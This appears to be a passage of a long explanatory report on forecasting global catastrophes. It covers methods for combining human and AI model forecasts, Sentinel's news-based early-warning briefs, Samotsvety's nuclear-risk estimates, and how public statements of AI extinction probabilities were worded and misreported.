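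The correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 resolved Metaculus questions without searching the web. On average, each model overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging the forecasts can't remove an error that all the models make. Removing the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

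The same study gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, because a surprising outcome makes nearly everyone wrong in the same direction. The gap between people and models may therefore be smaller than it appears.

The study also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human crowds, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but mostly because both moved towards what eventually happened. After accounting for that, the models had no statistically significant influence (p = 0.36).

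This is weak evidence that people's forecasts have stayed independent. If the influence was as large as the study's best estimate, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The comparison also used the first crowd forecasts after February 1, 2023, when people had barely started using chatbots.

Newer models still tend to make similar forecasts. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five models on 113 questions from 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model specially trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers then tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among the models. The best combination included four of them. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out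 GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other.

Grok 4 was only third in accuracy, so a slightly worse forecaster can be more useful to a group than another copy of a better one. The researchers chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, which probably makes the team look better than it is. Their formula also replaces any forecast below 5% with 5%. That protects against very bad logarithmic scores on ordinary questions, but it would raise AIRO's 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 to 5%.

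Letting different models read each other's reasoning seems to improve their forecasts slightly. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revise their forecasts after seeing each other's answers. When all three had the same background information, the logarithmic score of their median forecast improved by about 4%, but three copies of one model did not benefit.

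### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The largest experiment on combining human and machine forecasts predates today's language models. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* ended in May 2020 after nearly three years, and the agency says it improved accuracy by 10% over forecasts from people alone. The machine forecasts came mostly from statistical models that extended past trends in data such as oil prices and interest rates.

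SAGE was one of the competing systems. Between April and November 2019, its 547 forecasters and a separate control group of 538 answered 398 questions. Both groups came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs. On the 0-to-2 version of the Brier scale, the best SAGE method had a score of 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the best control method.

Adding machine forecasts at the end produced only 3% of that improvement. Benjamin and colleagues got the other 97% by applying SAGE's formula to the human forecasts from both groups. Some SAGE forecasters had seen a machine's prediction before making their own, so the machines may also have helped indirectly. But the winning method drew on both groups, so it had forecasts from about twice as many people as the control method.

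Adding the team's strongest statistical model to the human forecasts improved accuracy by 2–3% on questions where the model was available, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The winning formula gave one machine forecast the same weight as forecasts from eight average people on questions with a clear series of past data, and from four on the rest. Those weights would be hard to justify for a catastrophe with no past data.

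Machine forecasts helped more when there were fewer human forecasters. When the researchers randomly removed people, accuracy held up better if the formula included a machine. Mach在 forecasts could therefore be useful for specialised questions about catastrophes, which often attract few answers. For example, only four nuclear experts answered one of the XPT's questions about nuclear weapons. However, the machines also made a few terrible forecasts, often because of faulty data, and such a mistake would have more effect on the combined forecast in a group with only four people.

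### Asking a second person only when needed

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that uses no weights. One person and an AI system separately answer a yes-or-no question. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right 56% of the time. In another 9.8% of cases, the AI is wrong but both people are right, and in 16.8% the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. The method is therefore right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote among three people and 80% for the AI alone. Because the second person is needed only when the first disagrees with the AI, the method uses an average of 1.38 people per question,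 compared with 2.42 for the majority vote even if the third person votes only to break a tie.

On 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the method was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority vote. On 422 ForecastBench questions, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 4.5 points more accurate. But the AI alone did better than the method on both datasets, and on four others about subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. The people were too inaccurate compared with the AI, or made too many of the same mistakes, for the combination to beat it.

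The human forecasters were ordinary people recruited online. Berger and colleagues did not test superforecasters, who are closer in accuracy to a good AI system. The method should work best when the human and AI forecasters are similarly accurate.

The current method can't handle small probabilities because the researchers turned every human forecast above 50% into a "yes" and every one below it into a "no". If a person gave a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and the AI gave it 20%, both would count as "no" and nobody would consult a second person. A team could instead consult one whenever the two forecasts differ by more than a factor of ten. That seems a reasonable way to use scarce experts, although nobody appears to have tried it.

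### When a worse forecaster still helps

An AI system can improve a forecast more accurate than its own if it tends to be right about where that forecast is wrong. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, call this relative competence. They compared four language models with 4,974 existing forecasts from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models. None of the language models could search the web or see the forecast it was supposed to improve.

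Their basic formula moves the existing forecast part of the way towards the model's. If a market gives an interest rate cut a 70% chance, a model says 55%, and the model's weight is 0.2, the result is

70% + 0.2 × (55% − 70%) = 67%.

The model's weight is estimated from earlier questions. The weight is positive if the market's forecasts were usually too high when the model's were lower, and too low when the model's were higher. If their disagreements were unrelated to the market's errors, the model gets no weight, however large those disagreements were. The full method uses several models, estimates a separate weight for each source, and then adjusts the combined forecast for calibration.

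The best language model had a Brier score about 25% worse than the existing forecasts. Combining model forecasts with the existing ones still improved on the existing ones alone by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The gain was about 5% on Manifold Markets and 7% on INFER, but less than 1% on Polymarket, where it could easily have been chance. The models' total weight in the combination averaged 0.20 on the questions with the fewest participants and only 0.03 on those with the most, probably because prices in busy markets already reflect most of the information a language model has.

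When the model was shown the existing forecast before making its own, the measured value of its forecast fell by about half, which is a good reason to keep forecasts separate until they are combined. But Tiwari and colleagues generated the models' forecasts after the events had happened, so the training data may have included some of the answers. In a later test on 1,173 questions, the improvement was similar in size but not statistically significant.

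Other attempts to improve on market prices have had mixed results. *AIA Forecaster* tested its AI system on markets that closed in April and May 2025. The market was more accurate than the AI, with a Brier score of 0.111 against 0.126, but a blend that gave the AI about a third of the weight beat both. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested four models on markets that opened in September 2026. A blend that gave AI 20% of the weight scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market's 0.176.

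The market isn't always the better source either. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compares 16 weekly markets on US flu hospitalisations with FluSight, a combination of forecasts from many research teams. The best blend gave the market no weight. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested predictions about new businesses and found that combining the best human with the best AI model did worse than using the model alone.

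So a weight that worked for one source can fail for another, and the only reliable way to set it is to look at past questions of the same kind, which don't exist for catastrophes. Tao and colleagues also excluded every market with a price below 10% or above 90%, so their result provides little evidence even about ordinary unlikely events.

### From eight forecasts to one figure

Suppose five people and three AI models separately estimate the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill at least 10% of humanity by 2050. The people's estimates are 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1% and 4%, and the models' estimates are 2%, 3% and 4%.

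The geometric mean of odds is 0.57% for the people and 2.9% for the models. To decide how much weight each group gets, assume an error correlation of 0.2 among the people and 0.77 among the models. The five people then count as 2.8 forecasters and the three models as 1.2, so the people get 70% of the weight and the models 30%. The two groups' odds are 0.00577 and 0.0297, and combining them gives

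0.00577^0.7 × 0.0297^0.3 ≈ 0.0094,

or a probability of about 0.9%.

Other reasonable rules give higher answers. Equal weight for the two groups gives 1.3%, the median of all eight forecasts is 1.5%, and their plain mean is 1.9%. The team should therefore choose its rule before anyone submits a forecast, so that nobody can pick the rule that gives the answer they want.

If the team had chosen the weighted rule, it could report a chance of about 1%, with individual forecasts ranging from 0.1% to 4%. It should also report the separate figures of 0.6% for the people and 2.9% for the models, because readers should know that the two groups differ about fivefold. The range of individual forecasts isn't a confidence interval. If all eight people and models missed the same fact about how pathogens spread, the true chance could easily lie outside it.

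The 70% and 30% weights also rest on the generous assumptions that one person and one model are equally accurate and that the two groups' errors are unrelated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a reason to doubt the second assumption, because the models overestimated most on largely the same subjects as human crowds had before ChatGPT (*r* = 0.87, though across only five subject areas). If the models had learned their views on pandemics from surveys of experts like these five, their forecasts should get less than 30% of the weight.

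### What nobody has tested

None of these studies combined superforecasters' forecasts with those of a leading 2026 AI system. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition used statistical models and online workers, the confirmation tree used a 2024 language model, and the relative-competence study used fairly small models with no access to news. Nobody has measured how strongly people's and models' errors are correlated on catastrophe questions, so the correlations in the worked example come from ordinary questions.

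Researchers could directly test ways of combining forecasts in simulated worlds, where they can find the true chance of a rare disaster by replaying a game. People and AI systems could forecast separately, and researchers could see whether the mean, the median or the geometric mean came closest to the true chance, and whether extremizing helped or hurt. The best rule for a game might not be the best one for nuclear war, but the test would at least involve probabilities as small as those of real catastrophes.

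## How do forecasting teams pick warning signs out of the news?

Before anyone can combine forecasts about a danger, someone has to notice the danger and turn it into a question. In most of the studies described so far, the organisers supplied the questions. Sentinel, the group that watches the news for early signs of a global catastrophe, has to find its own questions every week.

### From millions of news items to a weekly brief

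Sentinel's programs collect millions of news items a week, and language models filter them, according to Sentinel's description of its newsletter. Forecasters then discuss the remaining items and attach probabilities to some of them. Sentinel has built separate tools to monitor Twitter and Reddit.

The models have to discard nearly everything in the first selection. If the programs collect two million items a week and the models wrongly flag one harmless item in a thousand, the forecasters get about 2,000 false leads. That is too many for a team like Sentinel's to examine closely. Sentinel reported in a funding appeal that it had five part-time forecasters, who cost about $85,000 a year between them, and half of one engineer's time. If the models discard something important, the forecasters may never hear of it unless they come across it themselves. Nobody seems to have published a measurement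 of how often this happens.

The team also needs to decide which dangers deserve attention. Samotsvety (2024) asked seven forecasters how likely various catastrophes were to cause more than a million direct deaths in any one year of the next ten, and discussed what the answers meant for Sentinel's work. The usual threshold for a global catastrophe is more than 800 times higher, but the lower one suits a team that wants to catch disasters while they are still small.

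Sentinel originally planned to respond to emergencies as well as predict them. According to its website, the forecasters would alert a response team first and the public second. Its model was VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that helped people find COVID-19 vaccine doses. Elsewhere, Sentinel lists nine members of the response team but calls it "somewhat inactive".

According to its funding appeal, Sentinel had given emergency response less attention that year because it was short of money. It wanted $130,000 for an alert system that would record volunteers' skills when they signed up, $150,000 a year for someone to lead the emergency work, and $100,000 that it could spend within 24 hours of a crisis. It had raised about $700,000 of a $1.6 million budget, but had not funded any of this work. Sentinel therefore mainly publishes warnings and depends on its readers to act on them.

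### Following a story to its number

In the brief of April 20, 2026, forecasters turned a few news reports into a probability. Anthropic had said that its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, was too dangerous to release. Sempere (2026) reported in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* that the company's chief executive had just met White House officials, that the Bank of England was testing AI risks to the financial system, and that German banks were examining them too. The forecasters estimated a 14% chance, with a range of 5% to 25%, that a cyberattack or series of attacks would cause more than $15 billion in damage by April 20, 2027.

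They cited three computer worms from the early 2000s, Klez, Sobig and Mydoom, as attacks that had caused at least $15 billion in damage. Three in about 25 years is a base rate of 12% a year, close to the forecast of 14%. But all three came when email was becoming popular. If no attack has been that costly in the 21 years since, Laplace's rule gives 1/23, or about 4% a year. The forecast is therefore close to the historical rate if the full 25 years are the better guide, but if the last 21 years are, it implies that AI roughly triples the risk.

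The forecasters also put a 5% chance on damage of at least $78 billion. Combined with their 14% chance of damage above $15 billion, this implies that an attack costing more than $15 billion would have about a one in three chance of costing more than $78 billion. The brief also gives "a median of $100B", which looks impossible given the 14% forecast. It is probably the middle forecaster's answer to the question about the worst 5% of outcomes, but a hurried reader could mistake it for the expected damage.

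In January, Sentinel's *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (2026) turned reports of American military movements into the question of whether the United States would strike Iranian territory before April. By April 20 the United States and Iran were at war, and the Strait of Hormuz, through which the Gulf exports its oil, was largely closed. At that point the forecasters gave a 55% chance that ships would pass freely for more than a month by November 3. Around the end of June, after traffic had recovered and fallen again, Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026) put the chance of traffic exceeding half its pre-war level at 43% for July 15 and 71% for October 15.

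These numbers track the war closely, but its most lethal consequence may have been hunger. In April, Sempere described how the closure had cut fertiliser exports and raised fuel prices, which would mean smaller harvests and could leave millions hungry. None of the nine probabilities in the brief's summary is about famine, though they include one for the Democrats winning the US Senate and one for a change in how Americans elect their president. Hunger is harder to turn into a question than an election, but a newsletter about global catastrophes should at least try to forecast it.

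Some of the mistakes are simpler. In another issue, the team used oil prices to estimate the chance that President Trump would escalate the war, assuming that oil would cost $150 a barrel if he did and $80 if he didn't. A market price of about $110 would then imply

(110 − 80)/(150 − 80) ≈ 43%.

The team had printed 13%. A reader pointed out the mistake in the comments and Sentinel corrected it.

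### An earlier date for superhuman AI

Sentinel also forecasts slower developments. Earlier in 2026, its forecasters estimated when an AI system would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown. Sentinel told a reader that the five individual medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The headline figure was the middle one, 2031, which the team had first printed as 2039. According to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), the group moved its date to about 2028 in November.

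If the same five people answered the same question, at least three of them must have moved to about 2028 or earlier to cause that change, because nobody's median had been earlier than 2030. They may still disagree a lot, as they did before. The average of their five previous dates was about 2036, and one forecaster's range extended to "never".

The revision fits Todd's finding that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than experts had, so the forecasters may have been correcting an old mistake as much as responding to new events. The revision also means that a team looking for early warnings has less time to notice the dangerous uses of one generation of AI before the next arrives.

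### Why most alarms are false

Any system that looks for very rare events will raise mostly false alarms, even if it is good at its job. Suppose that one week in 1,000 truly precedes a disaster. A detector catches 90% of those weeks and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, it will on average raise 0.9 correct alarms and 999 × 0.05, or about 50, false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

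0.9/(0.9 + 49.95) ≈ 1.8%.

Suppose that forecasters review every alarm and confirm 80% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 0.72 correct alarms and five false ones, so 12.6% of the remaining alarms are right. But because the forecasters also dismiss some real warnings, the system catches 72% of the dangerous weeks instead of 90%.

The team could respond by lowering the software's threshold for flagging a week. In the table's hypothetical case, the software then catches 99% of dangerous weeks but also flags 20% of the others.

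| System | Dangerous weeks caught | False alarms in 1,000 weeks | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90% | 50 | 1.8% |
| Software, then forecasters | 72% | 5 | 12.6% |
| More sensitive software alone | 99% | 200 | 0.5% |
| More sensitive software, then forecasters | 79% | 20 | 3.8% |

With the forecasters' review, the lower threshold catches seven more dangerous weeks out of every hundred, and quadruples the number of false alarms.

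The review probably helps less than the table suggests. The false alarms that get past the software are the ones that look most like real dangers, and forecasters who read the same alarming reports may make the same mistake. If they confirmed 30% of the false alarms instead of 10%, only 4.6% of the alarms they confirmed from the original system would be right. Forecasters help most when they have information the software lacks, such as that a missile test was announced months ago.

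One week in 1,000 is also far too high a rate for global catastrophes, because it would mean about four since 1945. The superforecasters in the XPT gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, which is equivalent to about one every 43,000 weeks. At that rate, if each catastrophe had a single week of warning, only about one alarm in 300 would be right, even after the forecasters' first, better review.

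### How sure should a team be before it raises the alarm?

The right threshold depends on what a warning can achieve. If the probability of disaster is *p*, a warning is worth giving when

*p* × (loss that the warning prevents) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm).

With software alone, 1.8% of alarms are right, so for the alarms to do more good than harm overall, a correct one has to do about 55 times as much good as a false one does harm. After the forecasters' review, the ratio only has to be about seven. A team considering the lower threshold should assess the extra alarms separately. In 1,000 weeks there would be about 15 more false alarms and 0.07 more correct ones, so the ratio would have to be about 200. A pandemic warning could easily meet that if it only made a few laboratories run extra tests, but this is less likely if it made a city evacuate.

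A team can use several thresholds. A 1% chance might justify an afternoon's research, while a higher chance might justify calling specialists or alerting the public. Sentinel puts a coloured symbol in the title of each brief. The January issue about warships was green, which may have been sensible because a war with Iran is not by itself a global catastrophe. The April issue was yellow. But one reader asked Sentinel whether there was a key to the colours, and another was unsure what the ranges after its probabilities meant. Outsiders can't count a team's false alarms unless the team publishes its rule for raising the alarm.

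### Samotsvety's estimate and the nuclear expert's

In March 2022, Samotsvety considered whether the risk of nuclear war justified leaving London. Its forecasters estimated a Londoner's risk of dying in such a war at 24 in a million for the month, and judged that for most people the lost work and inconvenience of leaving would outweigh that risk.

Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist and former Senate staff member, followed the same steps and got 370 in a million. He began with conventional war because he thought it would almost certainly come before a nuclear exchange. He estimated a 5% chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year and a 25% chance that it would turn nuclear. Multiplying the two gives a 1.25% chance of nuclear war a year, or about 0.10% a month.

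| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Scoblic's figure is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 times |
| London is hit, given an exchange | 18% | 65% | 3.6 times |
| A well-informed person fails to leave beforehand | 25% | 70% | 2.8 times |
| Someone still there dies | 78% | 78% | – |
| Chance of death within the month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 times |

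The largest disagreement was about whether a nuclear war would stay limited once it started. Samotsvety's 18% estimate implies that it probably would. Scoblic objected that strategists have argued about this since the start of the Cold War with almost no data. Russian doctrine includes strikes on political centres, and each side has a reason to fire its missiles before the other can destroy them. He also quoted the general in charge of US nuclear forces, who said in 2018 that the annual exercise always "ends with global nuclear war".

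Samotsvety's forecasters replied that not knowing whether something will happen doesn't make its probability 50%. They listed four possible outcomes, from an isolated accident to strikes on cities such as London. Complete ignorance would give each outcome 25%, and they put strikes on cities lower because of the fear of retaliation. Scoblic answered that the result depends on how someone draws up the list. A list with five kinds of limited war and one kind of unlimited war will make unlimited war look unlikely. He was right about that, but he admitted that his own 65% also came from judgment.

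The group thought two corrections would explain most of the gap. First, its readers were unusually likely to leave in time. Second, Luisa Rodríguez's estimate of 0.38% a year for a US–Russian nuclear exchange, which both sides had discussed, falls to 0.13% when the estimates behind it are combined using the geometric mean of odds. The first correction is reasonable and reduces Scoblic's figure to about 130 in a million, slightly above the highest individual forecast in the group. The second doesn't apply to his calculation, because he got his 0.10% from the chance of conventional war. Most of the remaining gap comes from the disagreement about escalation, which neither side could settle with evidence.

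In October, when Samotsvety roughly doubled its monthly estimate of the chance of a strike on London, it also made a longer-range forecast that allowed up to a year for each step. It gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, a 9.6% chance that nuclear conflict would then spread, and a 23% chance that London would be hit if it did. Multiplied together, these give a 0.36% chance of a strike on London.

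The update misreported Scoblic's forecast. He had put the chance of conventional war within a year at 5%, but the update presented this as the chance of a nuclear exchange within a month. It therefore gave his estimate for a strike on London as 3.2%, when his monthly figure was about 0.07%, nearly fifty times lower. Such mistakes are easy to make when a forecast has many steps, and anyone who read only the update would have thought Scoblic wildly alarmist.

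The October update also included a clear rule to leave major cities if Russia used even a small nuclear weapon in Ukraine. By the group's estimates, the chance of a strike on London within about a month would then rise from 0.02% to about 0.36% (2.5% × 14%). A rule like this is easier to follow than a probability because everyone would know when the event had happened. It would fail if the war escalated faster than people could leave, or if the danger came from an accidental launch with no earlier attack.

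Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in the year after the update. That is slightly more consistent with Samotsvety's 16% than with the 20% chance by the end of 2022 that a former US official had given Sempere, but one outcome can't show which estimate was closer to the truth. Sempere worried that the increase since March meant the group's earlier forecast was flawed, because a good forecast should already allow for the chance that things will get worse. Other members replied that the March forecast had covered only that month, and that the war might simply have taken one of its worse possible courses.

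### Do these teams warn earlier than anyone else?

There is no good evidence yet that Sentinel warns earlier than attentive news readers, markets or official bodies. No independent evaluation of its forecasts seems to exist. In its funding appeal, Sentinel published a calibration chart and a Brier score of 0.1777, but acknowledged that it was unclear what to compare the score with. The score is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. It is much worse than the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's market questions, but Sentinel may well have chosen harder questions.

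Even an excellent Brier score wouldn't show that the warnings came early, because a forecaster can score well by reacting sensibly to each day's headlines. Sentinel works mostly from public sources, so its advantage would have to come from seeing the importance of a report before other people do. By the time of the April brief on cyberattacks, the White House, the Bank of England and German banks were already paying attention. The forecasters were not the first to see the danger, but the numerical estimate they added may be useful.

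Sentinel has also estimated that, with full funding, its work would reduce existential risk by 0.035 percentage points, with a range of 0.004 to 0.11. The estimate comes from a model built on the team's own assumptions, and Sentinel conceded that it might be too optimistic.

Prediction market prices are dated, so anyone could compare Sentinel's probability for a ceasefire with the market price that morning. Outperforming the market would be fairly easy for pandemics. Markets can react to news immediately, but *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* points out that the traders usually lack training in epidemiology, and on flu they did worse than simple statistical rules.

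The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the US government set up in 1985 and which Sentinel names as an inspiration, is much easier to check. It rates how severe hunger is in each area on a five-step scale, projects the rating several months ahead, and later rates the area again. Researchers can count how often the projections were right, and how often the network missed a crisis or predicted one that never came. The network covers many areas several times a year, so there are plenty of outcomes to count. The check is imperfect because the same organisation makes both ratings, and because a correct projection can look like a false alarm if the warning brings food aid in time.

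Sentinel publishes enough forecasts for a similar check on everyday events. At nine probabilities a week, it would publish more than 450 a year, though some are conditional and will never resolve. An outside evaluator could compare each forecast with a market price and a simple base rate from the same day. To measure how early the warnings come, the evaluator would also need to know when Sentinel first mentioned each danger and when an official body, such as the World Health Organization, first warned of it. The list of dangers would have to come from another source, because Sentinel's briefs contain only the ones it noticed.

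## How should the chance of a catastrophe be stated to the public?

A team that decides to warn people still has to choose how to word the risk. On September 8, 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, wrote on X that AI might wipe out humanity and put the chance of this "within the next decade" at more than 10%. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline and a newsletter had changed this to a 10% chance by 2030. Researchers have tested some ways of wording a risk, and Hubinger's post is a useful example for considering those they haven't tested.

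### Words or numbers

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent had about 65% in mind, but the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

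Warnings still use vague phrases. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). One reader could take that as 2% within five years and another as 40% within a year.

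Kent's remedy was a table that tied five phrases to odds. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7%, give or take five. Colleagues he called "poets" objected that the table gave language a false precision, and he gave up on making it compulsory. Wark's survey of intelligence analysts, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that they broadly agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed about many other terms.

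The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted a table that defines the probability terms in its reports. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 people to read 13 sentences from an IPCC report, a few of them reworded, and estimate the probabilities its authors intended. Some people saw only the words, some could also open the panel's table, and others saw the numerical range printed beside each term.

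The table hardly helped. When people were asked for the lowest and highest values that "very unlikely" could mean, only 7.5% of those with the table gave a range entirely below 10%, compared with 4.6% of those without it. People's best estimates were also too close to 50%.

More people understood the probability terms as intended when the sentence also gave the numbers. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. About 16% of people read "very unlikely" as intended when they saw only the words, compared with about 32% when the range was printed beside them. For "very likely", the share rose from 19% to 37%. According to Fordham University, most people who saw only the words took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

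So nearly two-thirds of readers misjudged the extreme terms even when they could see the number. Budescu recommended always printing a range and redefining the terms to fit ordinary usage. Because readers tend to interpret these terms as closer to 50% than intended, calling a 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe "very unlikely" will probably make it sound far more likely than it is.

These vocabularies also lack words for many of the probabilities in catastrophe forecasts. The table applies both vocabularies to Hubinger's figure and to three medians from the 2022 tournament on existential risks.

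| Forecast | Probability | Kent's term | IPCC's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone within ten years (Hubinger) | Just over 10% | Almost certainly not | Unlikely |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (AI experts) | 3% | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | 0.38% | None | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | 0.074% | None | Exceptionally unlikely |

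If Hubinger meant 11%, he could have followed Kent's table and written that AI will almost certainly not kill everyone, and readers would not have taken that as a warning.

### Percentages, "1 in X" and the length of the period

A risk of 0.5% is also 1 in 200, or 5 in 1,000. The psychologist Stefania Pighin and colleagues reported in 2011 that people judged a medical risk to be higher when they saw it as "1 in 200" than as "5 in 1,000". Later experiments found a smaller effect. (The very large format effects described earlier came from asking people for their own estimates, which is a different task from reading someone else's.)

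Risks are harder to compare in the "1 in X" format, because a larger number means a smaller risk. In that format, the superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction are 1 in 263 for AI and 1 in 1,351 for nuclear weapons. They are easier to compare as 380 in 100,000 and 74 in 100,000. A writer reporting several small risks should use the same denominator for all of them.

The period matters more than the format. A risk of 0.5% a year sounds negligible, but over 30 years it adds up to

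1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 14%.

A yearly risk and the larger risk it adds up to over many years describe the same danger, as long as the yearly risk stays constant. In a 1978 experiment, Paul Slovic and colleagues told some people the chance of dying on a single car journey, about 1 in 3.5 million, and others the chance over a lifetime of driving, about 1%. People who got the lifetime figure were more likely to say they would wear a seat belt.

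When a risk is expected to change, its chance over one period can't substitute for its chance over another. At its launch in September, the AIRO dashboard of AI-made forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% for the next 12 months and 6% by 2050. A government needs the first number to decide what to do this winter and the second to decide whether to fund ten years of safety research. A newspaper can make the same forecast look reassuring or frightening by printing only one of them.

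### A single figure or a range

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces the public's trust, as forecasters sometimes fear. In their experiments, published in 2020, adding a numerical range to a figure such as the unemployment rate lowered trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. Statisticians had measured these figures, so the result may not hold for a guess about extinction.

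Forecasters can mislead the public if they hide the uncertainty in their estimates. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) gives the example of a financial adviser who puts the chance of a client's portfolio going bust at 0.05% and later admits that this was a guess. The client would be angry even if the adviser had been sincere, because people expect a professional's percentage to come from a calculation. Most of the probabilities they encounter, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, are calculated.

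Anyone who gives a range should also say whether it reflects one person's uncertainty or disagreement among several people, because the two can be very different. Samotsvety's highest and lowest forecasts of a Londoner's risk in March 2022 differed by a factor of about a million, yet each forecaster might have been quite sure of their own number.

### Comparison with familiar risks

A 40-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 2–3% chance of dying from any cause in the next ten years. If Hubinger's 10% estimate is right, AI is several times more likely to kill that person by 2036 than all other causes combined. This comparison conveys the size of the claim better than the percentage alone, but readers could easily give one person's judgment the same weight as a figure based on millions of death records.

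Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison explains why people were alarmed, since nobody would accept that risk from an aeroplane. It is inexact, though, because engineers can test an aircraft and count its failures, and passengers can refuse to board.

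Scott Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Steven Pinker points out that this is higher than Marco Rubio's odds of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Pinker also complains that Alexander's estimate has no date. The nomination will be decided by a known date, so the two numbers are comparable only in size.

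### How "within the next decade" became "by 2030"

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger answered that Coxon was correct and put the chance at more than 10% over "the next decade". Two deadlines were therefore circulating from the first evening, and only the later one came with a probability.

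Some outlets kept them apart. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* had both the figure and the ten-year horizon in its headline. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, used Coxon's deadline for Coxon's claim. Other accounts mixed the two posts:

- Axios quoted both accurately, but its opening sentence had three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade".
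- Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, gave Coxon the horizon from Hubinger's post and left the probability out of the headline.
- Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly and a few lines later described "the greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030".
- The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) used the same combination in the headline of an opinion column about pensions.

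So the horizon changed a lot, at least in these cases. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, or about 4.4% by the end of 2030, a little over four years after the post. To reach 10% by then, the risk would have to be about 2.4% a year. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, but he never gave a number for 2030.

Many headlines also left out that Hubinger had called the risk from existing models "low", which GDN Online did report. His wording made the mistakes easier, because he put the event in one sentence and the probability in the next, and began by endorsing a post with a different deadline. A single sentence such as "I think there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036" would have been harder to misreport.

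### The argument over P(doom)

People in the AI industry call such a figure "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom". The name doesn't specify what counts as doom. Shendruk defines it as the probability of human extinction and lists 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But the 25% that Amodei gave Axios was for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes much milder than extinction.

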